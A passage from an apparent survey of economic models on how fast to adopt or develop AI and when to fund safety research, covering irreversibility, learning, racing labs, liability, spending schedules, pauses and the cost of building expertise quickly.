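The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. The right side is the expected rate at which a sector suffers an irreversible disaster, multiplied by what it would then lose permanently. At the start, µ is high and the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so no sector meets the condition for adoption. As the gain grows and µ falls, the least dangerous sectors switch first. Adoption speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

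In the numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The disaster has a probability of 20 percent and, if it is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. According to the formula, the first sectors would switch after about 18 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and after about 9 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one, so faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later.

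Faster growth delays completion because the damage grows faster too, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a short delay gives up only a small fraction of the total benefit. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The decades in the example are less reliable than the reasoning. The 20 percent is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses, and early delay loses little benefit because the two technologies start out equally good.

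In this model, safety capacity would mainly lower η, the share of stuck sectors. If better preparation for withdrawing AI systems cut that share from a half to a tenth, then by the same formula the time to full adoption would fall from about 40 years to about 22 in the slower case, and from almost 60 to about 34 in the faster one. Safety capacity would therefore bring the benefits of AI sooner as well as prevent harm. The model does not include the cost of building this capacity or the time it takes.

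Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, though officials would still need to know which sectors those are.

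### When the harms appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that regulators may learn little about AI while nobody is using it. In his two-period model, a planner chooses the level of adoption in the first period, x₁, and can change it in the second. If AI is harmful, the chance that she finds out during the first period is equal to x₁. After a quiet first period, she lowers her estimate of the probability of harm from µ to

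µ(1 − x₁) / [µ(1 − x₁) + 1 − µ].

To put Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption into the same model, Gans replaces x₁ with a constant, λ:

µ(1 − λ) / [µ(1 − λ) + 1 − µ].

The two formulas differ in whether learning depends on adoption. If nobody adopts AI, the first leaves µ unchanged, while the second still lowers it. Gans calls the second kind of learning "lab learning". Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction between dependent and independent learning for land.

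Suppose that adoption brings a benefit b per unit in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. Let β be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the second period. If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting AI everywhere at once is worth

b − µd + β(1 − µ)b,

because she keeps AI in the second period only if it has proved harmless. This is positive if µ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if µ were below b/d, which is lower. The prospect of learning can therefore justify adoption that loses money on average in the first period.

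The table works through an example with b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, where the lab has an even chance of detecting a real harm. It gives the best level of adoption in the first period. (The figures come from maximizing Gans's payoffs directly, since two of the solutions printed in his manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

| Probability of harm | Can adoption be reversed? | No learning | Learning only through use | Learning only in the lab |
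|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | No | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.27 | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.27 | No | 0% | 45% | 0% |

In Gans's model, AI looks like a bad bet when the probability of harm is 0.27, so a planner who can study the harms in a laboratory waits for the results. A planner who can learn only through use should adopt AI everywhere if she can reverse the decision, and in a little under half the economy if she can't. At 0.20, AI looks like a good bet, and irreversibility is the only reason to hold back. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible adoption calls for caution when the planner is optimistic, but he thinks a somewhat pessimistic planner may need to use AI to learn about its harms.

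His argument is convincing for harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Laboratory tests may not show that students stop making an effort, or that a harmless-looking social media algorithm changes behaviour once millions of people use it. Such tests are more useful where the conditions of use resemble those in the test, as with drugs and building materials.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his planner always reaches the second period able to use what she has learned. Even on his assumptions, raising the damage from 4 to 100 lowers the highest probability of harm at which she should experiment from about 39 percent to about 2 percent.

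Better laboratory tests add to safety capacity, but they don't necessarily speed up adoption. If the probability of harm is 0.20 and adoption is irreversible, the planner should wait for the laboratory's results when it has more than about a 37 percent chance of detecting a real harm, and adopt at once when the chance is lower. Improving its tests may therefore give a government better reason to delay a release, because the delay now produces useful information.

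Gans treats spending on the ability to limit harm as a form of insurance. It lowers the damage d, which makes adoption safer but also reduces the benefit of finding a harm early. If adoption is reversible and people learn through use, a planner who can limit the damage has less reason to speed up adoption for the sake of learning. He also recommends funding several technical approaches to AI, because by the time a regulator discovers a fault in the dominant one, it may be too late to develop another.

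### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Most harms probably come to light partly through use and partly with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways. In the model, the firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Information arrives as the scale increases and as time passes, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for several years.

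The firm learns at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator cannot tell how much more the firm knows. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gain.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator sets for each period and adjusts as she learns. The firm may not exceed the cap, but it pays nothing if it stays under it. For example, a health regulator might cap a diagnostic system at 10 hospitals this year and raise the cap to 50 next year unless the first hospitals report dangerous errors. She sets the caps by working out how quickly she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information.

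Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule in their model guarantees society a better result than the cap. The guarantee is the expected payoff in the worst case, over every way the firm might learn and every risk-seeking preference they allow. In one possible case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so she cannot do better than her own plan. The harder part of the proof shows that she never does worse under the cap. A firm that stays below the cap does so because it gains more from holding back than from expanding, and since it is less cautious than society, society gains from the restraint too.

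They also show that, with a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a clearly better one. Under other policies with the same guarantee, she might want to change the rules partway through, and a firm that expected this could adjust its behaviour to influence the new rules.

The speed limit is "robust" only in a narrow sense, since a tax might do better if the regulator knew more about the firm. The guarantee also assumes that the regulator has the right initial beliefs and values the benefits and harms correctly, and that the firm cannot secretly exceed the limit and has no rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

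Safety capacity matters here because the cap depends on what the regulator knows. Since the guarantee equals the value of her own best plan, staff and tests that improve her information can raise it. An agency without them could still announce a speed limit, but would have little basis for raising or lowering it later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also outline a version of their model in which a harmful technology can become safe over time, as legislators pass laws and researchers develop safeguards. The technology is less likely to become safe at larger scales, so expanding it more slowly gives legislators and researchers more time. They take the rate of improvement as given, although it depends on research funding.

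### Rivals who would share the same disaster

A firm with a competitor may not be able to wait for information. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, which he expects to give the winner a decisive advantage. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are

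Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and he should lead if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D does not appear in this condition, so a player who expects his rival to deploy gains no protection from holding back, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the cost is 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player 500, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. If V is 100, the leader can expect to lose 30 and the follower to lose 100. Each would rather lead, even though deploying has a negative expected value for the winner too. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". The table shows how this range changes.

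| Case | V above which a player would rather lead than follow | V at which the leader breaks even | V at which the two players together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| Disaster costs each player 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| System has a 95 percent chance of being safe | 10.5 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Loser gets 20 percent of the prize | 20.8 | 171.9 | 262.5 |

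A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the break-even values without discouraging the race. More safety research narrows it considerably. But even with a 95 percent chance of safety, the players would race at values far below the level that makes deployment worthwhile for the two of them.

Tan doubts that a limited disaster would make AI developers more careful, as some people expect, because it would mainly raise estimates of D, which cancels out. It could even speed up the race if each player thinks his own system is safer than his rival's, since deploying first would then seem to protect everyone. But a disaster could also convince players that their systems are less safe than they had thought. In the example, a fall in π from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the value at which they start racing from 12.5 to 25, which is still very low. In Tan's account, a limited disaster has a larger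 effect if it persuades governments to change the payoffs.

Liability is one way to change them, because only the player who deploys would pay it. With a liability of P for an unsafe deployment and no prize for the loser, a player would rather lead only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)P] / π.

A liability of 100 raises this threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. To raise it to 262.5, where deployment breaks even for the two players together, the liability P would have to be 2D, or 1,000. Because a catastrophe might leave no court to collect damages, Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This differs slightly from his formula, which charges the developer only if the system proves unsafe. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. The certificate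 requires inspectors and reliable tests, which a government would have to develop well before the race ends.

Tan places his model in the real options tradition and lets V move randomly over time, but he derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, so neither the volatility of V nor its growth affects them. He doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait or the best time to deploy, leaving both to later research. The chance of safety rises with research time in his model, but he holds it fixed when deriving the thresholds, so they don't show what a player would gain from another year of safety work.

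The comparison also assumes that someone will deploy. If V is 100 and the rival is willing to wait, a player who waits too gets nothing, which is better than losing 30. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 RAND study that Tan discusses, find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while in his model the rival is already accelerating. So his conclusion is strongest when each side is convinced that nothing will stop the other. Monitoring could therefore matter a great deal, although Tan warns that a player who learns it is about to lose may rush to deploy.

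### When each lab adds to the shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less absolute conclusion. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) Tan's players face the same danger whoever deploys, so going second does not reduce it. In Gan's model, each of three labs adds to the danger through its own research, so a lab that slows down makes itself and everyone else somewhat safer.

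The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but if they survive, a lab that reaches the end of the period early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

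| Three labs | Share of computing power on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule that maximizes their joint value | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least

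Nr + κ(N − 1)s,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and s the prize's share of the industry's final value. In Gan's example this comes to 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule the labs would accept the delay for only 0.25 points, which is r. Of the difference, 0.5 points arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 points comes from the contest for the prize.

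The contest's role is large partly because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, a share too high for the other forces to explain. The size of that role also depends on the order in which the forces are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule would lower it by 21 points instead of 69. The common rule also maximizes the labs' own value, leaving out consumers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

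In this model, one lab can reduce the risk by itself, though not by much. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Safety capacity also lowers the risk, but racing labs use some of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 66 percent, compared with 63 percent if the labs kept their original speed. Raising the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent at every lab reduces the risk to 54 percent if the labs race and to 4 percent if they follow a common rule. Gan applies this to the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which provides for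 internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model, the audits can make development safer but don't remove the incentive to race.

Even under a common rule, the labs would not slow down if safety research made no progress. When Gan sets the rate of safety learning to zero, a slower pace only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

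## Numerical models of when to spend on AI safety

Most models of how fast to release AI take the safety research budget as given. Other models calculate when a funder or an AI laboratory should pay for that research. Their results are specific numbers, such as the share of a fund to spend each year or the minimum number of months the work can take. Most of their inputs are guesses, but the calculations help identify which guesses matter.

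### Spending a fund before an unknown date

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the charitable money meant for AI risk. She does not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, will arrive. She wants the best chance that its arrival goes well. Each year she spends part of her money on research and part on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With the values that Cook chose, the model is

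dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I.

M is her money and r is its growth rate, which starts at 20 percent a year and falls towards 8.5 percent. R and I are her stocks of research and influence, and x_R and x_I are her yearly spending on each. R includes skilled researchers as well as technical knowledge, so it covers much of safety capacity. The factor c falls as more groups compete for influence.

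Returns to spending diminish steeply. Doubling research spending in one year produces only 23 percent more research, so spreading the work over many years is much cheaper than doing it all at the end. Influence loses half its value in less than three years.

The chance of success is an S-shaped function of research and influence combined, so adding to them helps little when the funder has little of either or is already nearly certain to succeed. She chooses the spending schedule with the highest average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, after a discount of 2 percent a year for other disasters that would make her work useless. The table gives the approximate share of her money she should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

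| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10 percent (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 percent (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

An earlier date raises the spending rate in every row, and raises it most when the problem is hard. A funder with a hard problem and little time must spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can let her money grow until she can afford to reach it.

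Charities concerned with AI risk were then spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year, and Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend at least 5 percent. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent in relative terms in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median.

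The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He later drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he considered plausible. With these draws, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they support a moderate increase in spending much better than they support the 35 percent in the table.

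Some of the inputs are now badly out of date. In October 2022, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the median date for AGI at 2040, and by July 2026 they had moved it to October 2032. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as available to these donors for all causes, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. An earlier AGI date raises the model's recommended spending rate, but a smaller fund lowers it, because a funder who cannot yet reach the steep part of the curve should save. Anyone using the model today would need to enter new numbers, as Cook and Corlouer encouraged readers to do.

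Cook also extended the model to estimate the value of better forecasts, comparing a median date of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who went from being nearly certain of the later date to nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed her spending to match, would raise her chance of success by about 40 percent in relative terms. The opposite correction would raise it by about 20 percent. But changing her confidence in either date by less than 10 percentage points would make almost no difference. A funder who already takes both dates seriously therefore has little reason to delay spending while forecasters refine their estimates.

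### Why another model recommends less

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay by Michael Dickens, recommends much slower spending. In its model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If she has not paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, she can spend her remaining money on other good things, and its value to her is the logarithm of the amount.

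If the median date is about 2050, Dickens's funder should spend at most about 3 percent of her money a year. If it is a decade away, she should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade and 1 or 2 percent after that. If it is a century away, she should spend nothing for 50 years.

The two models differ probably in large part because they value leftover money differently. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets no value from money she still has when AGI arrives, so her only reason to save is to spend more on safety later. Dickens made the same assumption in an earlier version of his model, and the optimal share to spend each decade was much larger, sometimes all of it. A foundation that exists only to reduce AI risk is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder, while one with several causes is closer to Dickens's.

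Both models leave out the option value of waiting. The funder never learns whether the risk is real or how hard the problem is, so saving helps her mainly because investments grow.

Dickens's model also omits lead times. Money turns into research instantly and on any scale, so his funder can safely spend nothing for decades when AGI is far off. Cook and Corlouer's model has no lead times either, but its steeply diminishing returns make a last-minute rush expensive, which has an effect similar to a delay.

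### Building capacity before using it

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the problem of building safety capacity. Its funder starts with a growing stock of resources such as skills, people and trust. She can use some of it for work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as adding safeguards to current AI systems or calling in favours from developers. She should use no more than about 3 percent of the stock a year at first if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 percent if it is 2030.

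Dickens reached a similar result when a reader asked what would happen if labour were scarcer than money. He supposed that the field had 1 percent of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training expanded it by 20 percent a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. In the resulting plan, everyone builds capacity until 2050, and about 30 percent of each decade's labour goes to research afterwards. The plan includes no safety research in the half of cases where AGI arrives before 2050, which is a good reason not to follow such a model literally. This is presumably because so small a workforce could rarely succeed in those cases.

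Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a warning to the funder that AGI is a known, short time away. If she can then spend 10 percent of her money over six months, her chance of success rises by 36 percent in relative terms, and if she can spend 20 percent over a year, it rises by 56 percent.

In the model's results, the funder should spend more before the alarm rather than save more for it. This may be because Cook assumed that money would buy very little research in the final months, when only a few experts would have the necessary access. Doubling spending on research after the alarm would speed up that research by only about 4 percent, while doubling the research done beforehand would speed it up by 23 percent. On these assumptions, a late warning is worth much more to a funder who has already built up research. The assumptions are guesses, though, and Cook lists reasons why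 work after an alarm might be more productive, such as a clearer view of what AGI will look like.

### A minimum time for safety research

The working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates a lead time for safety research. It uses the same scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the leading lab. She has to commit before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

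The hazard at any moment is

(h + kv)e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating the current AI model for a month, v is the speed at which capability is increasing, and k is the danger of each unit of increase. S is the stock of safety knowledge. It reduces every later hazard, so what researchers learn from an early model still protects people from stronger ones. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard.

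Without any safety knowledge (S = 0), operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. S must therefore reach at least 4.05, the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the lab gave all its computing power to safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and lowering the hazard to the ceiling would take 17.2 months.

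At the lab's usual 5 percent share of computing power, one halving would take about eight months. Twenty times the computing power would make learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as what researchers learn by watching models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power.

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The minimum time is inversely proportional to the productivity of safety research, so at half of Gan's fitted value it is 34 months. Below 0.57 of the fitted value it exceeds 30 months, and no split of the computing power is enough to keep both promises.

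A productivity of 0.57 times the fitted value may not be enough, because a lab that gives everything to safety research cannot develop its models. Gan shows that one plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The lab does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and safety research gets the rest. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan does not know whether any plan would work for values between 0.57 and 0.69.

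These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements: the scenario's 18 months and 75 percent, the 12 months of permitted delay, and the estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan calculates the fitted productivity from that last estimate, using his own assumption that the regime amounts to a 12-month pause. The 0.57 is therefore the lowest fraction of one group's guess at which the promises could still hold. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of its output.

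He finds the same 0.57 when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the probability were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, his formula would give a minimum of 10.5 months and a required productivity of about 0.35. The finding that safety research has a minimum lead time is much more robust than the specific number of months.

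### Learning early or waiting for better models

A lab that can afford only one long pause has to decide when to take it. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the amount of safety knowledge gained in a month, and w the hazard of standing still for a month with the current model. For a short pause, each month reduces the total hazard by about

mA − w.

At the beginning, with safety research at its usual 5 percent share, the value of a pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The value falls over time because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. It reaches zero just before month 16.

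This calculation assumes that a month of research produces the same amount of knowledge at any stage and that the knowledge never loses value. Both assumptions favour learning early. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from weak models might not apply to strong ones. Waiting is then better only if the extra protection after a later pause outweighs the protection lost in the meantime and any added danger during the pause.

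Gan compares four cases in which the lab stops capability research for 12 months, moves the freed computing power to safety research, and then resumes its original path. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in probability if the pause begins at once (points) | Fall if it begins in the best month (points) |
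|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Learning first is best in both cases where knowledge keeps its value, even if research eventually becomes three times as productive. Capability grows slowly at first in this scenario, so by month 9 research would be only about a fifth more productive than at the start. If knowledge fades but research does not improve, waiting until month 2.1 gains just 0.03 points. Waiting helps appreciably, by 3.1 points, only if early knowledge fades and stronger models also make research more productive.

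Even then, pausing immediately achieves most of the reduction. Waiting gains more if development is slower. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start the pause in the last case is after month 26, and waiting until then gains 6.2 points.

The regulator's ceiling can also change the best date. None of these 12-month pauses keeps the hazard below 0.0492 a month. With a ceiling of 0.15 and the assumptions in the table's last row, the lab must begin its pause between months 13.5 and 15.8, because an earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect against the final models and a later one begins after the hazard has passed the ceiling.

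### Who gives up the computing power

A lab that expands its safety research has to take computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same scenario to ask which choice sacrifices less. Taking computing power from customers means they lose services now, but it doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and may also wait longer for the computing power that capability research will release once development ends.

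Whether customers or capability research would be the cheaper source of safety funding now depends on how much of that released computing power customers can use. If they could use all of it, their share of the lab's computing power would eventually reach 95 percent, and they would be the cheaper source. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 percent, and capability research would be cheaper. The two sources cost the same when the customers' eventual share is 63.5 percent.

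In the main example, the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Moving resources from those services to safety research, mostly early in the period, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best reduces the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

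However, this example assumes that half the lab's computing power goes to capability research. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending did not go to serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund safety.

In Gan's model, the lab should concentrate safety spending early because knowledge gained early protects more of the later development, and because customers value computing power more once the models are better. Growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner imply that safety spending should come later, since a society can shift resources towards safety as it grows richer. Gan attributes the difference partly to his assumptions that the danger ends when development ends, and that learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount.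 If learning depended on the amount, the lab would have more reason to wait, because its computing power grows rapidly.

Gan also compares a regulator who must fix the shares of computing power in advance with one who already knows how safety research works. Among the constant shares he tests, the first regulator does only slightly worse than the second unless safety research also speeds up capability. In this model, the regulator therefore gains little by waiting for better estimates of productivity before reserving computing power for safety. If safety work might speed up capability, she has more reason to find out whether it does before committing.

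The 11.5 percent is a policy setting, not an estimate of how much society should give up. Jones addresses that broader question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Gan notes that Jones asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, should fund safety research.

### Moving fast and pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths that occur during a delay, which the other models omit. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. For this argument he takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. It therefore leaves out the loss of future lives, the main reason many philosophers regard human extinction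 as especially bad.

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

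A high limit does not mean that an immediate launch is best, because safety research may reduce the risk. Let P be the current probability that a launch ends in catastrophe, and suppose it falls at a rate of g a year. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. To maximise expected lifespan, people should wait as long as

gP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

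The left side is the yearly reduction in risk, and the right side is the yearly loss from delay, mainly the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded.

If P starts at 50 percent and falls at 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, since waiting barely helps. At 10 percent a year, they should wait about nine and a half years, until P is 19 percent. At 50 percent a year, they should wait just under five years, until P is about 5 percent. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays at intermediate to slow rates of progress. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the delays in his basic model, but can shorten them if life after the launch would be both longer and much better. Treating each extra year of life as worth less than the last makes people more cautious.

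Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on the rate of safety progress changing once AGI exists. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems. Afterward, they can test AGI directly and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. Under these assumptions, the best plan for many combinations of inputs is to reach AGI quickly and pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it widely. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

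Gan's table gives less support to waiting, partly because the two models differ on when AI is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so developers can study a finished system before launching it without risking that catastrophe. Gan's model treats every advanced AI system as dangerous to operate, and a pause near the end prolongs exposure to the most dangerous ones. A late pause therefore looks attractive only if one is confident that developers can contain such a system while they examine it.

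The person-affecting premise matters at least as much. Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays that reduce the risk of extinction can be best for someone who counts future generations, but he leaves that analysis for later work. His argument for speed should not persuade a reader who rejects the premise, although the claim that researchers learn most from the finished system could still be true.

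In another version of the model, the developers do not know how dangerous their system is, but test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This policy does better than any launch date chosen in advance. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A pause of a few months would leave little time to build the capacity for such tests, so anyone who planned to pause late would have to fund that capacity beforehand.

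## Studies of firms: what it costs to build expertise quickly

A funder who has put off safety work can try to catch up by spending faster. Cook and Corlouer assumed that this would be very expensive, and their advice to spread spending over many years depends heavily on that guess. Business researchers have measured the cost of speed in companies building up research, foreign subsidiaries and oil facilities. Their results conflict, partly because the studies covered different kinds of work.

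### Why twice the money doesn't halve the time

*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) introduced the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost, or poorer result, of building the same capability in less time. For example, a company learns more from research by spending its budget at a steady rate than by spending the same amount in half the time. Similarly, a business student may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles every other input.

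The idea applies mainly to things a company cannot buy. It can hire a chemist tomorrow, but it has to train her in its own methods and earn its customers' trust through a record of honest dealing. Dierickx and Cool compare a company's know-how to the water in a leaking bathtub, where research spending is the flow from the tap and obsolescence is the leak. A manager can increase research spending at once, but know-how takes time to build up.

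An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* uses productivity, cycle time and limits on absorption to illustrate the costs of haste. A safety team could face all three. Ten people testing one AI model will probably not find twice as many faults as five, because they will often find the same ones. Some steps must also follow others, since nobody can design the second experiment properly before seeing the results of the first. And new recruits need time to make mistakes and learn from them. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a formal model of competing firms, derives the rising cost of speed from the first problem alone, diminishing returns to effort.

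Expertise is even harder to build quickly from a low base. Companies that already know a lot often find it easier to learn more, and progress in one area can depend on expertise in another, as when engineers get their best ideas from repair staff. A small research field has few experienced people to teach newcomers, however much funding it receives. But Dierickx and Cool note in a footnote that many kinds of capability have none of these properties, so the cost of building quickly has to be measured case by case.

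### A simple cost curve

Suppose a team's monthly progress grows with the square root of its monthly spending, which is what Gan assumed for part of his lab's safety research. The team can finish its work in 24 months by spending $250,000 a month, or $6 million in all. To finish in 12 months it must progress twice as fast, which takes four times the monthly spending and raises the total to $12 million. If the work takes T months, the total cost in millions of dollars is

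144/T,

so halving the schedule doubles the cost. With the steeper diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's model, halving it would multiply the cost by about five.

Shortening the schedule costs even more when some steps can't be sped up by spending more. If the team spends 6 of the 24 months waiting for results, a 12-month schedule leaves 6 months for the other work instead of 18. The cost then triples to $18 million, and the job would take at least six months on any budget.

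Going slowly also costs money. Suppose that, without any unavoidable waiting, the project needs managers, offices and equipment costing $250,000 a month whatever its pace. The total becomes

144/T + 0.25T,

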